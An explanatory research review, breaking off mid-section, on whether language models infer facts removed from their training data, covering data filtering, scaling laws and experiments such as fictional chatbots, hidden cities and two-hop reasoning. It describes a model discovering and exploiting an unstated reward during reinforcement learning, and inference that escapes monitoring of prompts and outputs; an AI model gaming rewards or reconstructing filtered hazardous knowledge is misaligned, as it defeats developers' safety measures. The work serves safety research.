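# Forecasting when language models can infer what their training data does not state

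## What is implicit inference, and why does it matter when it appears?

Implicit inference is a language model's ability to combine evidence from several training documents and reach a conclusion that no single document states, without writing out any reasoning. It matters to AI safety mainly because some developers try to keep models ignorant of dangerous subjects, such as the making of biological weapons, by removing documents about them before training. A model that can combine hints scattered across the remaining documents may recover part of what was removed. Experiments have shown this ability in a weak and unreliable form, but it is much less clear how it changes as models grow, or whether anyone could predict the change.

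### Training and prompting

A language model is a program that splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It does this using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, a developer feeds the model an immense body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that did come next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and rewards. Nobody enters facts by hand. Whatever the finished model has learned is stored in the weights, in ways that researchers still understand poorly.

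A trained model can draw on information in its prompt and in its weights. The prompt is the text the model is given when it answers. If a user pastes in a railway timetable and asks for the last train, anyone who reads the prompt can check the evidence. The weights hold what the model absorbed in training. The model no longer has the original documents, and a person who reads the prompt cannot tell which of them shaped the answer.

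Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model can use this text along with the prompt, and a human or a monitoring program can read it, but implicit inference produces no such text.

### Induction and chaining

Researchers usually call this ability out-of-context reasoning, meaning reasoning from premises that appeared in the model's training data but do not appear in the prompt. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) requires the reasoning to be non-trivial and absent from the model's context.

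Suppose a model trains on thousands of posts from a small town. No post gives the library's closing day, but people mention visiting on every day except Wednesday. If the model answers "Wednesday" when asked which day the library is closed, it has used induction from many observations. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) named this inductive out-of-context reasoning and defined it formally. It also showed that a model could identify an unnamed city from its distances to other cities. In the definition, one process, $\varphi_T(z)$, generates training documents that depend on a hidden fact $z$, here the closing day. Another, $\varphi_E(z)$, generates test questions that differ in form from the documents and that a model can answer well only if it has learned $z$. No training document appears in the prompt at test time. The hidden fact can also concern the model itself. *Out-of-Context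 Abduction* (2025) counts as induction the finding that models can describe the behaviour their own training is instilling in them.

Chaining needs far less evidence. Someone posts that the choir rehearses in St Anne's Hall, and years later someone else posts that St Anne's Hall is on Mill Lane. If a model is asked which street the choir rehearses on and immediately answers "Mill Lane", it has joined two stored facts. This is called latent multi-hop reasoning, and each stored fact counts as one hop.

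The two forms probably happen at different times. Evans assumes that chaining happens in the forward pass, the computation that produces the next token. If so, a model may store both facts perfectly and still fail to combine them when asked. In some inductive cases, part of the reasoning arguably happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to store many related observations. The inference could then be complete before anyone asks a question, so monitoring prompts and answers would not show it happening.

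It is also hard to prove that a model inferred an answer. Evans acknowledges that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or memorised the answer, so they look for questions whose answers are unlikely to be stated anywhere. When a fact has been filtered out of the training data, a single document that the filter missed would lead to the same correct answer.

### What a filter removes and what it leaves

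Data filtering means removing documents or passages on a dangerous subject before training a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) give one of the fullest public accounts of the method in *Deep Ignorance*. They compiled a list of terms typical of texts on biological threats, then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In one version of the pipeline, they ran a small trained classifier on the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. In the strictest version, they discarded everything flagged, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored around chance on one demanding test of knowledge related to biological threats, with no visible loss of general ability.

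A filtered model can still give a dangerous answer for reasons unrelated to inference. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models readily used the missing information when a passage in the prompt supplied it. Fragments of the targeted information can also remain in harmless documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases quoted in them. They therefore filter individual tokens as well as whole documents. Finer filtering is a reasonable way to remove such fragments because they appear explicitly in the text.

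Implicit evidence is harder to filter out. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every statement of a hazardous fact from the training data but leaves descriptions of standard laboratory protocols that bear on it. Each description is harmless on its own, so a filter that scores passages one at a time has no basis for removing any of them. Removing every passage with some bearing on the fact would also remove much ordinary biology.

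If someone deletes every post that mentions the town library's closing day, the remaining posts about Monday and Saturday visits are still enough, taken together, to work it out. A model that can combine those posts learns the closing day anyway, so the filter works only on models that cannot. How well a filter works therefore depends partly on the model trained on the filtered text, and a filter that worked for last year's model may fail for a larger one.

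Developers already filter the training data of models that they release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of tasks and the released version solved 81%. The released version's score does not establish implicit inference, because general programming skill could account for most of it, and so could material that the cuts missed. The two scores cannot distinguish these explanations, so studies of implicit inference use artificial hidden facts, where the experimenter knows exactly what the documents contain.

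Checking a filter directly means training a model on the filtered data, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback. A laboratory cannot easily repeat its largest training run to test a filter, so it would rather test the filter on small models. This works only if results from small models relate to results from large ones in some regular way.

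### Scale, loss and the power law

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters in a model ($N$), the number of tokens it trains on ($D$), or the amount of arithmetic that training takes, called compute ($C$). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the usual kind of language model, $C \approx 6ND$. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) built for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

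The quantity that scale predicts best is pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token the error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. Certainty in the right token costs nothing, and a probability of one half costs about 0.69. As compute grows, the average tends to follow a power law:

$$L(C) = E + \frac{A}{C^{a}}$$

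$L(C)$ is the loss of a model trained with compute $C$. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because natural text is never fully predictable. The positive constant $A$ sets the scale of the reducible error, and the positive exponent $a$ sets how fast that error shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate all three by training a series of smaller models. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, so the formula describes well-run training and does not show the choice between a larger model and more data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-examines a longer version that does show it, $L(N,D) = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, which has one term for the error due to limited model size $N$ and another for the error due to limited data $D$.

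The exponents are small. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found an exponent of about 0.054 for compute, using a version of the law without a floor. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 12%. Doubling the number of parameters lowers it by about 5%, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), and halving the loss takes roughly 10,000 times as many parameters. The law is useful despite these slow gains because it holds regularly over many orders of magnitude, so researchers can use small models to predict the loss of large ones.

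A scaling law fitted to experiments can still mislead. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different set-up and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They estimated that Gopher, an earlier large model, should have been four times smaller and trained on four times as many tokens. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) treats these laws as local regularities that are dependable as long as the architecture, data mixture and training method stay comparable.

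A bigger gap here is that loss is an average over all text, and only a tiny share of tokens depend on the library's closing day. The average can fall exactly as predicted while the model's ability to infer one hidden fact improves steadily, jumps, or stays the same.

### Three shapes a curve can take

As models are scaled up, the rate at which they recover a hidden fact may rise steadily. This is the easiest case to forecast, because a laboratory can extend the trend to estimate when models will reach a worrying level. But the trend applies only to models built in the same way. On a test of specialised knowledge, *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) found that the Qwen3 models gained 7.6 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, while the next generation, Qwen3.5, gained 14.8. A family 30 points short of a worrying level would need almost ten thousand times as many parameters at the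 older rate, but only about a hundred times as many at the newer one. Even a forecaster who had measured the older family carefully would have greatly overestimated the time left.

Scores may instead stay near chance for all the smaller models and then climb within a narrow range of scale. Researchers call such an ability emergent, and they dispute how many of the reported cases are real. The score itself gives little or no warning of such a jump. If the climb takes a threefold increase in compute and a laboratory's models are tenfold apart, one model may show no sign of the ability and the next may have it in full. Any warning would have to come from something that changes earlier, such as a finer score or a measurement inside the model.

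The points may also show no trend. This could mean that the ability is absent at every size tested, or that it depends on something other than size, perhaps the wording of the documents or the details of post-training. In either case, a small model's failure is almost no evidence about whether a large one will fail, so the laboratory has to test each new model.

### Three things called "sudden"

Discussions of surprise in AI often conflate changes along three axes, one of which is training time within a single run. A model may fit its training examples early and begin to generalise only much later, a pattern known as grokking. A laboratory that tests saved copies of the model during training can notice such a change before release, though possibly only days or weeks before the run ends.

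Another axis is model size, where the comparison is between separate models, each fully trained by the same method. Scaling laws describe this axis, and a threshold on it would make a forecast from smaller models fail.

The public mostly sees successive product releases, in which size, data and post-training can all change together, so a jump between releases is poor evidence of a threshold in scale. For example, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of tasks on the same test of software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%, even after the cuts to its training data. Yet *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial examinations, lists both models at the same size, 2.8 trillion parameters. On that test, scores generally rise with size across nine models (a correlation of 0.82), but K3.1 Pro still beats K3 by 3.5 points, which the study attributes to post-training.

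An ability can appear suddenly by one measure and gradually by another. A model might learn each of a thousand hidden facts abruptly, but at different times, so that its average score rises smoothly. And an ability that improves by ten points with every tenfold increase in compute will seem to jump by twenty if a developer's next release uses a hundred times as much.

### The forecasting question

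Let $p(C)$ be the probability that a model trained with compute $C$ on filtered data gives the filtered fact when asked, with no help in the prompt and no chain of thought. The filter, the fact and the remaining evidence must stay fixed as $C$ varies, because models can infer an easy fact with abundant traces using much less compute than a hard one. We also need to subtract the success rate from guessing, since a model that picks a weekday at random names the library's closing day one time in seven.

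What counts as "often enough to matter" depends on who is asking. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 1\%$, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct answer. Zhao points out that this helps only if the attempts are independent and something can pick out the correct one. A success rate of a few per cent may already be dangerous when answers are easy to check, as with attack code that either runs or fails. If checking takes a laboratory and months of work, one right answer among ninety-nine wrong ones is much less useful, so $p$ has to be higher to be worrying.

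We call that level $p^{*}$. The forecasting question is how much compute $C$ it takes for $p(C)$ to first reach $p^{*}$, and whether a laboratory can estimate that amount from smaller models before it trains a model that reaches $p^{*}$.

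## Do larger models infer more from evidence scattered through their training data?

Larger models usually infer more from scattered evidence in the comparisons that researchers have run. But most of those comparisons involve only two to four models, many of the scores are low, and on some tasks size makes no difference. The results show that a small model's failure is poor evidence that a large one will fail, but they are not enough to estimate $p(C)$, the curve a laboratory would need for forecasting.

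Most of the experiments use fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model a little further on a small set of documents. Pretraining a large model for every experiment would cost far too much. The drawback is that the model has already learned a great deal about the world before fine-tuning begins, and this matters a lot for filtering.

### The fictitious chatbots

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained models on descriptions of seven fictional chatbots. One of them, Pangolin, answers every question in German. Another, Aardvark, responds to the name of a country with its international calling code. The training documents never showed any of the chatbots answering a question. The researchers then gave the model an English question addressed to Pangolin and checked whether it replied in German. This is easier than inferring a fact the documents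 leave unstated, because they state the rule and the model only has to act on it.

In the first attempt, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored at most 6% after fine-tuning on 300 identical copies of each description. It had scored 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic marking. They then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), and accuracy rose to 17%. It reached 37% when they also included worked examples for three chatbots that were not part of the test. Adding worked examples without rewording the descriptions did not improve accuracy.

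Varied wording mattered far more than the number of repetitions. This result also means that two filters could leave the same number of documents about a subject but very different amounts of usable evidence. Facts discussed on the open web usually appear in many wordings, so the reworded version is more realistic.

### What the size curve looks like

Berglund and colleagues compared four GPT-3 models, using both rewording and worked examples. The table gives the average over all seven chatbots for three wordings of the test prompt, then the results for five of the individual tasks under the main wording.

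| Score | Smallest model | Second | Third (6.7 billion parameters) | Largest (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, main wording | 10% | 14% | 29% | 37% |
| Average, another plain wording | 9% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| Average, prompt written as Python code | 0% | 1% | 7% | 19% |
| Repeating a fixed phrase | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Giving a calling code | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Giving the opposite of a word | 0% | 0% | 40% | 70% |
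| Judging whether a text is positive | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Answering in German | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages rise with each increase in model size, and the researchers found the same pattern with a separate set of tasks. The shape of the rise is much less certain. Under the main wording, accuracy rose 15 points from the second model to the third, and 8 points from the third to the fourth, which has 26 times as many parameters. Under the other plain wording, those gains were 3 and 13 points. A forecaster who had tested only the three smaller models would have extrapolated quite different curves from the two wordings.

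The individual tasks look less smooth than the average. Nearly all of the smallest model's 10% comes from repeating a fixed phrase. On calling codes and opposites, the two smaller models scored zero and the third scored 40%. No model answered in German under this wording. The average hides these differences because each task takes off at its own size, if it takes off at all. A laboratory worried about one particular dangerous fact is in the position of someone watching a single row, and the calling-code row gave no warning in the two smaller models. (The marking was all-or-nothing, so it may have hidden partial progress.)

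The researchers tested only two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-1, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Across the seven tasks, the smaller model averaged 22% and the larger 23%. The larger model scored higher at repeating the phrase (98%, up from 76%) but lower at finding opposites (31%, down from 51%). *Out-of-Context Abduction* describes this line of work as showing log-linear improvement, meaning that multiplying model size by a given factor always adds the same number of points. That roughly fits the GPT-3 averages, but I would not extrapolate from it, and the larger LLaMA-1 model is less than twice the size of the smaller one.

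Larger models do better partly for reasons that have little to do with inference. For example, a model that does not know Zimbabwe's calling code will fail the Aardvark task however well it has learned the description. To separate inference from the ability to do the task, Berglund and colleagues also tested the models with the task description in the prompt. Larger models again did better, and every model did better than when it had to rely on training. The gap between the two conditions widened from the third GPT-3 model to the largest, so performance improved more when the description was in the prompt than when it was only in the training data.

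The researchers also asked the models to describe a chatbot's behavior rather than imitate it. With enough training data, even the smallest models learned to give these descriptions almost perfectly, but they remained much worse at acting on them. A small model can therefore remember information without showing any ability to use it, so testing what it remembers would be little help in predicting what a larger model could do with the same documents.

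### Combining two documents

In a harder version of the experiment, the prompt described the chatbot without naming it, for example as "Latent's AI assistant". One set of documents linked the invented company Latent to Pangolin, and another linked Pangolin to German. The best model, LLaMA-1 with 13 billion parameters, scored 9%, and this figure depended heavily on the wording and the task. Under one wording, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, which is hard to explain unless they had joined the two facts. Without the German task, most wordings gave scores of about zero, and under one of the exceptions only the largest model improved.

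This is a form of chaining. The 9% figure is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-3 is, as Evans notes, much weaker at multi-hop reasoning than recent models.

A low rate of success can also grow through further training. In the main experiment, Berglund and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered as Pangolin in German only 9% of the time. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each answer and training favours high-scoring ones. The program awarded up to one point for a positive film review and ten points for writing in German, though the prompt did not mention German. Models previously trained on descriptions of Pangolin discovered the larger reward and answered in German 88% of the time after 500 updates. Models trained on the same documents without those descriptions never discovered it. Modern post-training uses much reinforcement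 learning, so a rate measured straight after pretraining could understate what the released model does, at least where using the inferred fact is rewarded.

### Finding a fact that no document states

The experiments in *Connecting the Dots* are closer to the filtering problem because their documents never state the hidden fact. Treutlein and colleagues built five tasks using the scheme described earlier.

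In the city task, the researchers gave five large cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and compass directions between these and known cities. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not just pick a near neighbour, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances. Each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model gave the right name 56% of the time. It could also use what it had inferred to answer a question about local food. Given five dishes, one from the right country and the others from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

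The coin task required the model to pool far more observations. Each document reported one flip of a coin, and the model had to tell whether the coin landed on its favoured side 70% or 80% of the time. Suppose the two are equally likely, and someone counts the heads $H$ in $n$ flips and guesses 80% whenever $H$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. The chance of a mistake is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(H \ge \tau \mid 0.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(H < \tau \mid 0.8).$$

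Even with the best choice of $\tau$, this falls below 10% only when $n$ reaches 122 flips, and below 5% only at 200. These limits apply to any reasoner, but the models trained on 1,500 examples per coin.

When asked directly, all the models preferred the answer "80%", including those trained on 70% coins. But the models trained on 80% coins consistently gave that answer a higher probability. By comparing these probabilities, the researchers could identify which coin 22 of 24 fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 and all 8 copies of GPT-4 had trained on. The evidence therefore had an effect that the models' preferred answers did not show. A laboratory looking for early signs of inference should probably record the probability a model assigns to the filtered answer, as well as whether the model gives it.

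The other three tasks were more abstract:

- In the function task, the model saw inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names, and then had to write each function's definition.
- In the mixture task, the outputs came from two unnamed functions chosen from a set of five, and the model had to pick out the right pair.
- In the parity task, it learned whether eight variables were 0 or 1 from statements about whether sums of several of them were odd or even.

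GPT-3.5 gave the correct parity values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It did poorly on the mixture task, though better than chance.

On the function task, the model could define $x-1$ about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define $x+5$, often answering $x+2$ or $x+3$ instead. Treutlein and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including experimental noise and the way the model splits text into tokens. The same model can have very different success rates on two facts of nearly equal difficulty, so a laboratory learns little about one filtered fact by measuring how often the model infers another.

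The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and asked the same questions, without allowing any written reasoning. GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks than it had after fine-tuning, and essentially failed on three. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had worked out the hidden values during fine-tuning, since recalling stored examples at question time would probably have worked no better than reading them in the prompt. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with simpler material in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They trained models on relations such as $a<b$ and $b<c$ and asked about $a<c$. The models mostly beat chance but did not answer every question consistently, and the analysis suggested that the core of the reasoning took place during training.

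### GPT-3.5 against GPT-4

Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on the same data as GPT-3.5 for four of the five tasks, leaving out the function task because of its cost. GPT-4 did better on all four, even though they had chosen the training settings using GPT-3.5 alone, which if anything should have favoured the weaker model.

The averages don't show how much GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 depended on the question, even when the hidden fact was the same. GPT-3.5 could not tell a biased coin from a fair one, while GPT-4 did this very well. But GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at stating exactly how biased a coin was. A laboratory that asked only one kind of question could therefore easily miss the improvement.

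The researchers also checked how well each model had learned the training task. On the city task, GPT-4 did better, with a typical error of about 180 km against 280 km for the other model. On the other three tasks, the two models predicted new examples of the training data equally well, but GPT-4 still inferred more. A developer who tracked only the models' loss on these documents could not have forecast that difference in inference.

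Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that the ability "may improve with scale". OpenAI has not given outside researchers access to the architecture, training data or fine-tuning method of either model, and any of these could account for the difference. Two models of unknown design also can't show whether improvement speeds up or levels off as models grow. The researchers repeated the parity task on Llama 3, an open model, with similar results, which is reassuring about the method but adds no information about the effect of size.

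A newer pair of models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, has the same problem. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson trained both on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots, including Pangolin, and then reversed the earlier test. The prompt showed examples of a chatbot's behaviour without its name, and the model had to identify the chatbot. This is abduction, or inferring the explanation that best fits the observations.

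When the prompt contained at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin, the chatbot that replies in German, at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when the prompt contained no examples. GPT-4o failed on the other two chatbots, and for Axolotl, which uses words beginning with vowels, examples made it less likely to give the right name. GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in seven rounds to use more and more words beginning with vowels. A copy of GPT-4o already trained on descriptions of Axolotl needed four rounds to reach the level that an ordinary copy reached in seven. For GPT-4o mini, earlier training on the descriptions made no significant difference.

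Imran and colleagues conjecture that GPT-4o's larger number of parameters explains the contrast, and they suggest that the ability is emergent. Their data fit a gradual rise just as well. One model scored zero and the other succeeded on one chatbot in three, which doesn't show how the ability changes at sizes in between.

### Where size helped little

In contrast to the chatbot results, *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) found that fine-tuning models on general declarative statements influenced what they later generated, but that the effect depended only weakly on model size. I suspect the results differ because a statement in the training data may slightly shift the output of models of any size, whereas carrying out a whole task because of it takes skills that small models lack. The difference between recalling and acting in the chatbot experiments is consistent with this. If I'm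 right, a forecast based on small shifts in what models say would underestimate how much model size matters for more demanding uses of the same information.

A model that learns "A is B" does not thereby learn "B is A", a limitation called the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014". This did not make the model more likely to give his name when asked to complete "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called". Several groups found the reversal curse at about the same time, and Evans describes it as a fundamental limitation of models that generate text one token after another. If the order of words in the training data causes the problem, adding parameters may not fix it, and some evidence that a filter leaves behind would be useless because it states facts in the wrong order.

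The reversal curse has exceptions, though. In the function task, GPT-3.5 could work out an input from an output, although it had only seen them in the opposite order. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this worked because the model already knew how to invert simple functions, whereas the link between an invented mayor and an invented town is arbitrary. The curse is therefore weaker protection against models inferring facts that have some logic behind them, as many facts in science do.

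Larger models can even do worse at some kinds of inference. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports experiments on very small models of several widths, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Compositional reasoning, which combines known relations, improved steadily with size, but analogical reasoning did not. Models of width 64 almost never learned analogical reasoning, those of width 128 and 256 were more likely to, and at width 512 it became harder again. It was also much more sensitive to the training settings than compositional reasoning. These are toy models, and the reversal may well disappear with better settings, but the results suggest that a larger model's failure does not necessarily show a lack of ability.

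In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026), a fairly large model did not make an inference that the experimenter expected. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) to favour sports teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both copies' political answers changed substantially, but in much the same way and with no clear lean. I put little weight on this as evidence about size, because each copy trained on only about a hundred examples and supporting a Southern team doesn't imply conservative politics the way a set of distances implies Paris. The result does show that training on narrow data can change a model a great deal without producing the inference a human would draw.

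### A new name for an old concept?

A simpler explanation for most of these results is that fine-tuning only attaches a new label to a concept the model learned in pretraining. Before it was fine-tuned on distances, GPT-3.5 could already name the country Paris is in and the food people eat there. On this view, each fine-tuning example slightly strengthens the link between "City 50337" and the model's internal representation of Paris, until the code name activates the whole concept. The model can then answer questions about City 50337 using what it learned about Paris in pretraining.

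Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this directly in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, along with an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025). In that experiment, a model trained to choose risky options describes itself as a risk-taker, even though the word "risk" never appears as a label in its training. Wang, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged.

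Wang and colleagues then examined how the add-on changed the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as the model processed different texts. The add-on pushed the state along almost exactly the same line whether the text was a training example or an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Researchers call such a fixed push a steering vector. In the model trained to be cautious, the words closest to the add-on's average push included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages. Next, they trained a single steering vector from scratch to replace the add-on. In the city and function tasks, they applied it only where the code name appeared. This vector did as well as the add-on or better, though the words closest to such vectors were harder to interpret.

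That is good evidence for the deflationary view. One fixed push cannot contain a new theory of geography, so the knowledge that makes the answers correct must already be in the model. Shaki and colleagues' work also supports this view, since they trained only the representations of new tokens and left the rest of the model unchanged.

Wang and colleagues found that the learned vector bears almost no resemblance to the difference between the model's internal states for "London" and for the code name "City 12345". The two should be similar if training just made the code name point to London, so that explanation fails. Vectors from repeated training runs on the same function also differed considerably, so there are apparently many ways to push a model towards the same answers. The researchers call their explanation a "fuzzy hypothesis". They tested one model at one size, so their results do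 not show whether larger models find such vectors more easily.

When they applied the add-on to all of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, Gemma almost completely failed the city and function tests. Gemma did far better when they applied the add-on to a single well-chosen layer, probably because the add-on then had less room to overfit the training examples. Someone who had tried only the first method would have reported that a model of this size can't do the function task. Some of the smaller models' failures in the other experiments could have similar causes.

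I think the objection is mostly right about the mechanism, but it is less reassuring than it might seem. No document said that City 50337 was Paris. The model could have attached thousands of concepts to that name, and the evidence led it to the right one. The town library example also involves a concept the model has already learned, Wednesday. Many facts that a developer would want to filter have this form. They link things the model has already learned about, such as a familiar substance and a familiar procedure, and the dangerous part is knowing that the two go together.

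### What if the filter removed the concept itself?

Filtering could also leave the model with only a faint concept or none at all. A failed trial by Treutlein and colleagues hints at what would happen then. When they used Ankara as the hidden city, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after they added distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. The researchers attributed this to a strong bias from pretraining towards famous places, and chose large, well-known cities for the main experiment.

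The 56% success rate is for very prominent concepts, and the model still missed one as well known as Ankara. If a filter makes a dangerous concept much rarer in the training data, I expect the model to need more evidence to infer it, and to give some better-known neighbour as its answer until then. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that correct and false inferences from new facts come from the same mechanism, a tendency to associate concepts whether or not one bears on the other. A filtered model might therefore give plausible wrong answers more often than right ones. This would make the filter most useful where answers are hard to check.

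However, a model can sometimes build a missing concept from parts. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on functions with large random constants, such as $x+883$, which it had probably seen rarely, if ever, as functions in their own right. The model learned to define these functions because it already had the parts, such as addition and the number 883. Whether a filtered fact is more like Ankara or more like $x+883$ probably depends on whether the filter also removed the parts. A filter aimed at one dangerous protocol would leave most of the parts in place, while one that removed a whole branch of virology would leave fewer but make the model less useful.

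This is also where scale could matter most. A larger model trained on more text will presumably have learned rare concepts better and have more knowledge to combine, so it might be able to infer more after the same filtering. But the fine-tuning experiments can't show this, because they all began with models that had undergone ordinary pretraining. Berglund and colleagues acknowledged that tasks such as answering in German were already familiar to GPT-3, and called for tests on tasks with no examples in pretraining. Imran and colleagues likewise note that both mechanisms they propose in *Out-of-Context Abduction* depend on strong associations formed in pretraining.

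A proper test would remove a harmless concept from the pretraining data, keep the indirect evidence for it, and train models of several sizes by the same method. This would be expensive, but it would measure $p(C)$ for the case that matters to filtering.

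## How fast has the ability to chain stored facts without written reasoning grown?

The ability has grown quickly from one generation of models to the next. GPT-4, released in 2023, answers about one in ten questions that require joining two unrelated facts without written reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, answers six in ten, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 2026, can answer some questions that require joining four or five facts. Larger and smaller models of the same generation differ much less, and a forecast of $p(C)$ depends on the difference between them.

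### Early signs that size helped with only half the task

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined the internals of three LLaMA-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) as they completed phrases such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother. Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity, the item that the two facts share.

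For the first hop, the researchers measured how strongly the model's internal state pointed to the name "Stevie Wonder" just after it had read the description. They changed the description, for instance by naming a different song, and counted how often the signal was stronger with the original. Chance would give 50%. At the best layer, the three models scored 71%, 72% and 78%, in order of size.

For the second hop, they nudged the internal state $x$ in the direction that most increased this recall signal, $R(x)$. They then checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to the one it made when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. If $S(x)$ is the similarity between those two predictions, the second hop counted as present when

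$$\left.\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,S\big(x+\alpha\nabla R(x)\big)\right|_{\alpha=0} > 0.$$

This held in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, so the largest model did no better than the smallest. Yang and colleagues thought this might reflect a fundamental limitation of the architecture or of pretraining. The result agreed with earlier work by Press and colleagues, who found that larger models learned more individual facts but failed to combine them about as often as smaller ones did.

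The flat result is weak evidence of a ceiling, though. The test records only whether a tiny nudge helps, so a model could get much better at using the bridge entity without changing the count. The test also follows only one route through one layer, and the researchers say it may understate the models' ability.

### Two new facts, or one new and one old

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, looked at models' answers instead, using invented facts that no model could already have memorised. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Each fact came in 30 wordings, and the two facts in a chain never appeared in the same document. For 450 of the 693 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models to chain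 facts. The test used the other 243 chains.

The models recalled the individual facts and did well when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, all four did no better than chance. The two open models also assigned the correct answer about the same probability as an answer picked at random from the test set, so this measure showed no sign of inference either. In the coin experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, a similar measure did detect inference that was not visible in the models' preferred answers.

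One possible reason is that the model stores the facts in the wrong order, since it must look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training the first facts into early layers and the second facts into later ones, but the model still failed to chain them. It succeeded when both facts were in the same document.

Llama 3 8B could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The researchers taught it, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew the real fact only about 65% of the time, so it answered roughly 30% of the questions for which it knew both facts.

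The researchers don't know why one real fact makes such a difference. They suspect that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer separately from learning to use "Hay" as the subject of a question, and that the two internal representations don't match. Perhaps pretraining aligns them by presenting a real entity in many roles. That would fit with another result. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained from scratch combined facts only about people they had already seen in combined facts.

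The difference matters for data filtering. This evidence suggests that it is hard for a model to combine two obscure facts from separate documents, but much easier to combine an obscure fact with a textbook one.

### Right answers without any chaining

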